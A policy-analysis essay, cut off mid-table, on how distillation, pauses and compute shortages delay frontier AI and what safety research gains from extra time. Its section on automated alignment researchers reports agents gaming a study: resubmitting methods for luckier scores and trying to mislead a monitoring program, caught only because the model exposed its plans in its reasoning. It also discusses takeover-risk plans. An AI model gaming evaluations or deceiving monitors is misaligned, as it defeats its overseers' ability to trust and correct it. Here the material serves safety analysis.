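The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated from evidence such as the distillation experiments with DeepSeek-R1 that Chinese laboratories win back 6.5 months of that lead. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, likens this to giving them four times as many chips. That matches the estimate if every doubling of compute is worth the same, because a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and a fourfold advantage is two.

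ChinaTalk adds the 6.5 months to China's current seven-month lag and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. It suspects the true figure is somewhat higher, because drafting includes more than distillation. The total does not appear to include the two months for unreleased models, which would raise it to 15 or 16 months.

The addition confirms less than it seems to, because taking 6.5 months from 13 leaves roughly the measured gap, and adding them back returns to the institute's starting point. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how chips are converted into months. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, the frontier's effective compute must be growing about 13-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would be growing only about 2.6-fold, near the bottom of the published range. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows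 fivefold a year, as in the worked case, the same chip advantage is worth 10.3 months. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, it is worth 8.5.

The conversion's second assumption, that both countries' algorithms are equally good, has the opposite effect. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, and without drafting, Chinese laboratories would have to find for themselves many of the methods they now copy. The gap would therefore be wider than an estimate based on chips alone.

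Ho guesses that distillation saves a follower several-fold in compute, though not tenfold. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. By the institute's conversion, a threefold saving is worth about five months and a sixfold saving about eight. The sixfold figure comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Ho treats the figure as an upper bound because distillation was only one part of how its developers trained it. Savings on single tests vary too much to settle the matter, with several-fold savings on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.

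*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that although outputs from frontier models give a new reasoning model a good start, they are not the main source of Chinese progress, and cutting off access would not slow it much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise points to original work in Chinese papers. Neither gives an alternative estimate in months. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, claims that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if it also closed the loopholes in its chip controls.

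In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of his reasoning, that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard to surpass the leader. Zhang acknowledged that the ban was causing ByteDance to fall behind. His admission supports the idea that distillation helps companies keep up, although it concerns only one company and nobody has measured how far ByteDance fell behind as a result.

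The other event is the effort by Anthropic and OpenAI to block distillation, which includes hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap between American and Chinese models, then three to six months, could grow to about nine. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so the change can't be attributed to the measures against distillation alone.

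It is also too early for a clear result. Even if a follower stopped, its gap would grow by only one month per month. If losing distillation halved its speed, the extra 6.5 months would take 13 months to appear. Chinese laboratories may find ways around the blocks. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Developers can still see a coding model's actions and check the resulting code with software tests, so a follower can learn from the code without seeing the reasoning.

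If China could not draft, it would be roughly nine to 16 months behind, allowing for faster algorithmic progress at one end and unreleased models at the other. The 13-month figure is a reasonable middle value.

### What happens when the leader stops

Copying can bring a follower level with the leader but no further, so it matters if the follower would be far behind without it. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish between the capability China builds with its own chips, people and data and the capability it derives from the United States. When the leader stops, only the homegrown capability can advance the frontier.

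In the worked case, the rival country is six months behind. Suppose it would be twelve months behind on its own research alone, and drafting makes up the other six. Its own research then needs twelve months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. How quickly the gap closes before then depends on how drafting works. Drafting might close half of the remaining gap, so that it helps less as the rival gets nearer. Or it might give a constant six-month boost as long as there is a better model to copy. The table shows the rival's position in months of normal progress, where negative numbers mean it is behind.

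| Months after the leader stops | All progress homegrown | Drafting closes half the distance | Drafting gives a constant boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | −3 | −4.5 | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 | +3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 12 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | +12 | +6 | +6 |

A twelve-month stop delays the frontier by six months if the rival makes all its progress on its own, and by twelve if half of the rival's position comes from drafting. A longer stop adds no further delay in either case. If drafting gives a constant boost, the leader's lead is gone after six months.

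If drafting closes half the distance, the follower moves at half speed, as it does on average in Gan's diffusion model. The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never passes it. Unlike a water-skier, though, Chinese laboratories also make progress on their own, and the table assumes that they do so at their normal rate throughout. That rate may fall if the leader no longer shows which directions are worth pursuing.

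A rival company with about as much compute as the leader depends less on drafting, so a leader that stops alone gains little more than its lead over that company, which is three months in the worked case.

### Existing capabilities keep spreading

A delay at the frontier does not stop others from reaching capabilities that already exist. In MIRI's estimate in the previous section, the compute needed to match a given capability fell 16-fold a year at the median level. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 × 10²⁴ after a year and 4 × 10²³ after two. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would be about 10²⁵ operations after two years.

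Few kinds of delay would prevent training runs of that size. A ban on runs larger than today's would still allow them, and developers could do them on existing chips during a chip shortage. A leading developer that pauses voluntarily does not affect other developers' runs. To slow this spread, governments would have to restrict much smaller runs, the publication of methods and the release of open weights, and they still couldn't recall models that people have already downloaded.

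The spread of capabilities matters most for misuse. 80,000 Hours advises people to expect any danger in today's most powerful American AI to come from China about six months later. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. If the resulting model has open weights, users can run it where no company monitors their requests.

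Normally, defenders can use the best closed models for several months before anyone can download an equivalent. A freeze at the frontier removes this head start. Open-weight models that were four months behind would catch up after four months at their normal pace, or after eight at half that pace. For the remaining four to eight months of a twelve-month freeze, an attacker could have a model as strong as any defender's. The freeze would still help defenders, because the strongest available attack tools would stop improving while defenders fixed the weaknesses those tools can exploit.

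## What safety research needs from extra time

A freeze helps defenders only if somebody uses the time to find and repair weaknesses. The same is true of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The amount of alignment research done in an extra year depends on five inputs: researchers, compute, access to the most capable models, labour by AI systems, and calendar time for steps that must be done in sequence. A delay increases some of these inputs but not others.

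### The five inputs

Researchers have to judge what experiments on today's models imply about the next ones, and nobody yet has a reliable way to automate that judgement, so the work is limited by the number of capable researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. A delay adds people slowly. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the field's staff and donors, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, ten extra years would multiply the number of people by 2.6 to 9.3.

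Compute limits research that has to reproduce what happens in a real training run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, but they did not test whether the corrections persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Testing this would require running that reinforcement learning, which takes many chips if the model is large. A delay adds compute for safety only if developers give safety teams some of the chips freed from capability research, as in the more productive of Gan's two pauses.

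Safety researchers need access to the strongest models because some failures appear in those models first. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure new to the frontier has no benchmark, or standard test, so nobody can measure progress against it. Researchers need to use the model to build that test. If a delay freezes the frontier, they get more months with the current best model but none with its successor. If the developer keeps its best model to itself, outside researchers get no access to it.

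AI labour suits tasks that require many attempts and have a clear score, such as trying a hundred versions of a training method to see which makes a model lie least. During a freeze, a safety team with enough chips can run more copies of existing AI systems, but the copies don't get better.

Some safety research takes time that a bigger budget can't shorten. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may show up only when an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) has been working for days. If each trial takes three days and its result determines the next, ten trials take a month, even with extra staff or chips. Every delay gives this research more time, but only as much as the net delay, which is six months for the hardware freeze in the worked case.

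### What AI researchers can already do

Much of the hope for a short delay depends on AI labour, because a team can add AI workers in an afternoon but cannot train people that fast. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues directly tested how much such workers can do. They built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them one type of failure at a time.

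| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the documents or tool results it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage the task doesn't need |
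| Deception | States, under pressure, something it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

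For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open-weight model of two to seven billion parameters.

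A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. It averaged these shares so that a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified, whatever their safety score. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

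According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the distance, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on, and in almost all automated audits that questioned the models over several turns.

As a human baseline, the team recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures. The team implemented these ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without harming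 the model's other abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted once and could not revise, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which tends to be too high because the scores are noisy. In the most striking result in Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the distance on deception and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The 28 human researchers may not have been the strongest available, since people at leading laboratories have more time and resources to develop an idea.

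Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search, and people refine what the agents find. The low cost of agents makes this attractive. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that train the target models, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than one person working for eight hours. In this setting, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose for themselves.

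The work took little calendar time, which is the important result for the value of a delay. If a safety problem has a good benchmark and a training run lasts half an hour, agents can make large gains in two days, so an extra year is far more than they need. The year is worth more for problems without good benchmarks or short training runs.

### Systems more capable than people

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) separates the question of whether alignment research can keep pace now that models help build their successors from the question of how people could align models smarter than themselves. The August study mostly concerns the first question. In nearly all of it, a strong model corrected much weaker ones.

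In one experiment, a weaker model corrected a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This is the closest evidence so far to the case that matters, but Opus 4.8 was only slightly stronger, at 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index against 156 for Sonnet 5. The score also covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was working to reduce. Neither result shows what would happen with a model whose behaviour people could not judge.

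*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why that case is different. It distinguishes tasks with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, from tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. Alignment research includes many tasks of the second kind. Nobody can safely put a very capable system in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the capable system.

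Safety researchers also have to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Suppose five studies each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If any error would come from the same shared assumption, the chance is one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that using AIs as researchers makes this problem worse, because copies of a model have the same weights and training data and so are likely to make the same mistakes.

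Training on human approval adds to the difficulty because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Some errors are also unlike human ones. For example, an agent might give a test of hidden motives a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Other sciences recover from bad judgement by trial and error, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium. In alignment, the trial that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

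The August study found a mild version of the problem. A second monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the model resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from these attempts. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

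AI labour makes human judgement scarcer, because agents can produce far more research than people can check, and people check it badly. Chen and colleagues add that alignment could improve more slowly than capability even with AI researchers working on both, because feedback on capability is easier to get. If they are right, a delay that stops capability research while AI agents continue safety research is worth much more than one in which agents speed up both.

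### How much time different levels of political will could buy

The inputs also depend on who is behind the delay. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks five situations by how much political will exists to reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Greenblatt gives each situation a lead time, the time available for safety work before someone less careful moves ahead.

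| Plan | Who provides the time | Lead time | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Large investment in safety and a slow, controlled advance |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick handoff of research to AI systems |
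| D | A small team in a company that gives it little support | Almost none | Use of limited compute to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Nobody | None | Attempts to raise political will |

In October 2025, one researcher judged the risk of takeover to be 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, and concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D.

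The difference of 68 percentage points reflects more than extra time. A world that could carry out Plan A would have ten years, but also more safety researchers, more compute for them and more careful leaders. A ten-year delay without these, caused by a chip shortage for instance, would achieve less than Plan A. Plan A's ten-year delay matches the one in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario.

The worked case falls between Plan B and Plan C. A full year of delay is the minimum for Plan B. The leader's three-month lead over a rival company and six-month lead over a rival country are both within Plan C's range, and the lead over the company, which matters first, is nearer the bottom.

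### Why a late month can be worth more than an early one

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when to launch superintelligence if safety research gradually lowers the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe. In part of the paper, Bostrom drops the assumption that this research proceeds at a constant speed and divides the future into phases.

In Phase 1, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, does not exist yet. Researchers can study only its forerunners, so their progress is moderate. Phase 2 starts when AGI exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Researchers can then study the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then diminishing returns as researchers use up the best ideas. He divides Phase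 2 into four parts to represent this change in pace.

One of his settings starts with Phase 2 already under way. The table is for a system that would have a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe if its developers launched it immediately.

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in risk, relative to its current level | Risk at the end | Percentage points removed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
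| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 1.7 |
| 2b | 12 months | 25% | 10.5% | 0.29 |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.04 |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Falls very slowly | Less than 0.02 |

The 3.6 months of phase 2a remove more risk than the next six years together. How long to wait depends on what waiting costs, which in Bostrom's model is mainly that people die before they can benefit from a successful launch. The simplest version of the model implies that another year is worthwhile as long as

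yearly fall in risk > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

P is the current risk of catastrophe. The yearly chance of dying is 1 in 40 today (m₀) and 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch (m₁). The right-hand side is roughly the chance that a person dies during the year and so misses a launch that would have gone well.

At the end of phase 2b, P is 10.5 percent and the right-hand side is about 2.2 percentage points. The risk is still falling by 3.0 points a year, so waiting until then is worthwhile. In phase 2c it falls by only 0.5 points a year, so the best pause is 2a plus 2b, or 1.3 years. The formula leaves out refinements that Bostrom includes, such as giving less weight to the distant future, but in this setting it reproduces his answers for all seven levels of starting risk. The best pause is zero for a system that starts at 1 percent risk, 3.6 months at 5 percent, 1.3 years at 50 percent, and 6.3 years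 at 80 percent or more.

Bostrom finds a similar pattern in most of his eight settings. If safety research has had 20 years at a good pace before AGI, the best pause is never longer than 3.6 months. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

With the same numbers, an extra year before AGI lowers a 20 percent risk to 19 percent, because Phase 1 research in several of his settings reduces risk by 5 percent a year. An extra year that starts when AGI arrives lowers it to 11.4 percent. Six months at that point, the net delay in the worked case, lowers it to 13.2 percent, which is about four fifths of the reduction from the full year.

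The speeds of 70, 25, 5 and 2 percent are Bostrom's illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Bowkis and colleagues' objection is strongest for phase 2a, where the fast progress comes partly from the AI system's own work. If reviewers tend to miss the system's mistakes, the measured risk would fall faster than the real risk.

In a further version of the model, Bostrom lets developers test the system as they make it safer. They don't know in advance how dangerous it is, so the best plan is a rule for responding to the results. In one setting, testing moves the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI arrives and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

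The length of Bostrom's pauses depends on whose interests count. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people already alive. They have 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would give them about 1,400. In his simplest model, launching immediately is therefore better than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds about 97 percent. He also finds that in many settings people should reach AGI sooner than they otherwise would. Bostrom notes that for anyone who gives weight to future generations, even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction. His reasons for thinking that safety research speeds up once AGI exists don't depend on whose interests count.

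### The case for delaying early

A late delay is worth more per month, but only if the developer recognizes when to start it. That may be difficult, since Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of advances and deployments. In the worked example, the most productive phase lasts 3.6 months. A company that takes three months to agree that its system has reached that phase has lost most of it, and may have deployed the system in the meantime.

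Late pauses are also hard to sustain. Bostrom observes that it is unclear who is currently ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. Suppose the leader in the worked case pauses alone when its system carries a 20 percent risk. It can wait three months before the rival company catches up, which lowers the risk to 14.8 percent. The best pause, 1.3 years, would have lowered it to 10.5 percent, so the leader gets a little over half the possible reduction in risk.

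The temptation to resume will be strongest when the systems are most valuable. Other dangers may also be growing then, because systems close to AGI could help people make biological weapons or push rival states towards war. When Bostrom doubles the ordinary death rate to represent such dangers, the best pause for the 20 percent system falls from 1.3 years to under seven months.

Evenly matched rivals could agree to pause together. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. Diplomats could hardly negotiate these terms and get inspectors in place within the 3.6 months when the pause would be worth most, so the agreement would have to be made before that period begins.

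An early delay also gives safety research time to build capacity that no one can buy at the last minute. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects talent to be scarcer than money, because new projects take time to start and new researchers take time to train, and it doubts that funders could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars. If automation came later, governments would have more time to learn about the risks. The final advance would probably also be slower, giving people longer to use AI researchers that they can still control.

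Early delay also has drawbacks. Researchers spend it studying systems that may differ from the ones that turn out to be dangerous. Current models learn from human writing and so absorb a good deal about human values. Forethought raises the possibility that this makes them unusually safe, and a long delay makes it more likely that superintelligence comes from some other method. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they will be less willing to pause again.

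A company with a secure lead, or governments with an agreement already in force, would do best to save most of their delay for the end. Few developers are in that position today. For everyone else, delaying early is safer, and it is most useful if they spend the time training researchers, building tests and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a later pause.

### A checklist for any delay

Readers can compare two proposals that each promise an extra year by checking whether each delay would increase the input in each row, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The last column lists the work that suffers if that input does not grow.

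| Input | Question to ask | Work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Will more people work on safety, because of training, new funding or transfers from capability research? | Judging what experiments imply about stronger systems, and checking what AI researchers produce |
| Compute | Will safety teams have more chips than they would have had? | Large tests, such as whether a correction survives a full training run |
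| Model access | Will safety researchers, including outsiders, have longer to study the strongest model before a stronger one replaces it? | Finding and measuring failures that weaker models don't show |
| AI labour | Can safety teams run more AI researchers, or better ones, while capability teams do not? | Searching through many possible corrections for a failure that has a good test |
| Elapsed time | How many months of net delay remain after continued progress and rebound? | Long trials in which each step depends on the one before |

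## Delay through a shortage of compute

A shortage of compute can slow AI without anyone deciding to slow it. Developers still want to expand as fast as they can, but they can't get money, buildings, electricity, memory or processors quickly enough. Compute keeps growing, but more slowly, so a shortage usually delays AI less than a freeze of the same length.

### Why each expansion takes longer

Lead time is the time between planning a new model and deploying it. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year of lead time, because larger investments depend on slower kinds of work.

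| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | Cloud companies accept bookings hours or days ahead |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years | Negotiation and delivery |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Construction |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Construction in several stages, and a gigawatt or more of electricity |
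| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | Machines that take 12 to 18 months to arrive, then installation and tuning |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About three years of building, plus permits and preparation |

From the first row to the last, investment rises by four tenfold steps and lead time by four to five years.

Long lead times matter more because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion in advance. Nobody knows what it would earn, and the hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, already cost nearly $10 billion. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each extra year of lead time postpones that decision and all the later ones.

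In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI projects a date of about 2035 if lead times are longer.

The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, a job that typically takes one to two years, and a government willing to spend heavily could speed up other projects. Epoch AI accepts that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimates, though it doesn't expect anyone to shorten them enough to prevent a slowdown.

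The largest AI labs had not slowed down by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. It also reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The world's stock of AI chips grew only about threefold in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it increased.

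A laboratory can keep doing this until few chips are left to take from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will use 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its yearly spending from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

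Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the slowdown earlier. It estimates that growth in global AI compute has already fallen from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold a year, and projects that it will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. The main cause is a limited supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Epoch AI estimates threefold growth for 2025, so the fall so far may be smaller.

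### Memory, power and money in late 2026

The shortage of AI chips is mainly a shortage of memory, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which competes with ordinary memory for the same silicon wafers. Three companies make about 90 percent of DRAM, the standard type of working memory. The contract price of one common memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

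Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by years. The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese memory company, does not expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). It had already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The Czech report *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (Root.cz) adds that one of SK Hynix's new plants, costing $13 billion, will start up only in 2030. Memory makers profit when customers sign long contracts, so they have an interest in predicting a long shortage, but they are also spending heavily on new capacity.

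Electricity is short too, at least in the United States. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data-centre developers will lack 32 gigawatts through 2028, about a third of what they need. CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain* notes that this figure already accounts for on-site generators and fuel cells. In November, EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reported that about five gigawatts of planned capacity may open a year late, in 2029.

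Some chips, which the industry calls "dark GPUs", already sit unused for lack of power. According to Singh (2026), in *Explained*, Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of Nvidia server racks in August and about $3 billion worth a month after that, and stored some in warehouses until it could get power.

Money could become the tightest limit. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and over the past year it spent $42.4 billion more cash than its business brought in. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares have fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, as investors worry that AI spending will slow.

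### What a year of slower growth gains

In the worked case, training compute grows fivefold a year and supplies half of all progress. Suppose a shortage halves that growth for twelve months on the logarithmic scale that measures progress. Compute then rises about 2.2-fold instead of fivefold and contributes three months of normal progress instead of six.

If algorithmic progress continues at its usual pace, it contributes six months, so the year brings nine months of progress and the net delay is three months. If it slows in proportion to compute, it contributes three months, as compute does, and the net delay is six months. Under the research law in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the net delay is between 3.7 and 4.4 months for the two values of β used earlier.

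Halving compute growth would be harsher than the slowdown Europe 2031 describes, in which growth falls from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold, or about two thirds of the earlier rate. Each year at that slower rate delays AI by two months if algorithmic progress keeps its pace, and by four months if it slows in proportion.

A shortage may also take time to slow training. Epoch AI noted that laboratories could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Those chips would have to come from experiments or serving customers, so algorithmic research or revenue could suffer first.

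### Getting more from scarce chips

A shortage of compute gives firms a reason to work on efficiency. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. It predicts that firms will put more effort into running models cheaply, charge more for the largest ones, and move ordinary users to smaller ones.

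To answer a request, a model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the processors busy. Then it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a record of the conversation from memory. The processors are partly idle while they wait, which is one reason memory matters so much.

Engineers have the chips process other users' prompts during the idle time. They can also have a small model guess several tokens ahead and let the large model check all the guesses in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that guessing ahead multiplies the total output of a set of chips by 1.6 to 2.

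A gain of that size could offset much of a year's shortage. Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve customers and doubles the output of those chips. It can then serve the same customers with a quarter of its chips, which leaves 1.5 times as many for training and research. In the worked case, the shortage leaves the company with 2.2 times less compute than it would have had. Having 1.5 times as many chips for training and research recovers about half of that loss, or 1.5 of the three months lost from hardware growth.

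The actual offset is probably much smaller. Most large providers are likely to use the technique already, and they can gain from it only once. With demand growing tenfold a year, serving paying customers would also use many of the freed chips.

It is also doubtful that scarcity makes firms improve their methods faster. Second Thoughts considers it an exaggeration to say that Chinese companies found more efficient techniques because they were short of chips, since American laboratories, which have far more chips, have been cutting the cost of a given capability about tenfold a year. If so, a shortage steers research towards efficiency without speeding it up overall, and the shortage in the worked case would gain at least about three months.

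### Competition for chips inside firms

Companies that run short of compute must choose between products, training and research. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, OpenAI began shutting down its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding assistant, Codex, was rising to four million developers a week. Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic's failed attempts to save compute accidentally made its coding assistant worse at least three times, once for more than a month.

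Research teams lose chips too, even well-connected ones. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneer of modern AI. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*.

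### Who gains ground

A shortage can change which competitors lead, because they enter it with different stocks of chips and different contracts. According to Ojha's *The Compute Crunch*, a leaked OpenAI memo claimed in April 2026 that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by securing too little compute. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make that claim, but Epoch AI's estimates also put OpenAI ahead at the end of 2025, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, compared with perhaps a million or more for Anthropic.

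Anthropic then reduced the gap by renting compute from a competitor. It agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 1's successor and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A company with fast-growing revenue can therefore outbid others for chips it failed to order.

Smaller firms have less chance of doing so. The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure* cites Morgan Stanley's view that a few large, creditworthy companies are getting most of the electricity, which could "squeeze out" others. Start-ups in India wait three to four months for chips, according to *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026). Customers who commit for three years get capacity more easily, but a start-up can rarely predict its needs that far ahead.

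In the worked case, the rival company starts three months behind. If the rival has secured its chips and only the leader runs short, the leader makes nine months of progress in the year and the rival makes twelve, so they finish level. If the leader's algorithms slow as well, the leader makes only six months and the rival finishes three months ahead. The frontier is three months late instead of six, because the rival has moved it forward. If only the rival runs short, the frontier isn't delayed at all, and the leader's advantage grows from three months to six, or to nine if the rival's algorithms slow as well.

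A shortage does little to stop existing capabilities from spreading. High prices push users towards smaller models, which Epoch AI expects to match today's frontier models quickly. The Indian payments company Juspay already does about 95 percent of its AI-assisted coding with freely available models on chips it controls.

### Safety teams in the same queue

The checklist from the previous section shows what a shortage gives safety researchers.

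| Input | Effect of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Researchers | No increase, since scarce memory gives nobody a reason to move staff or money into safety |
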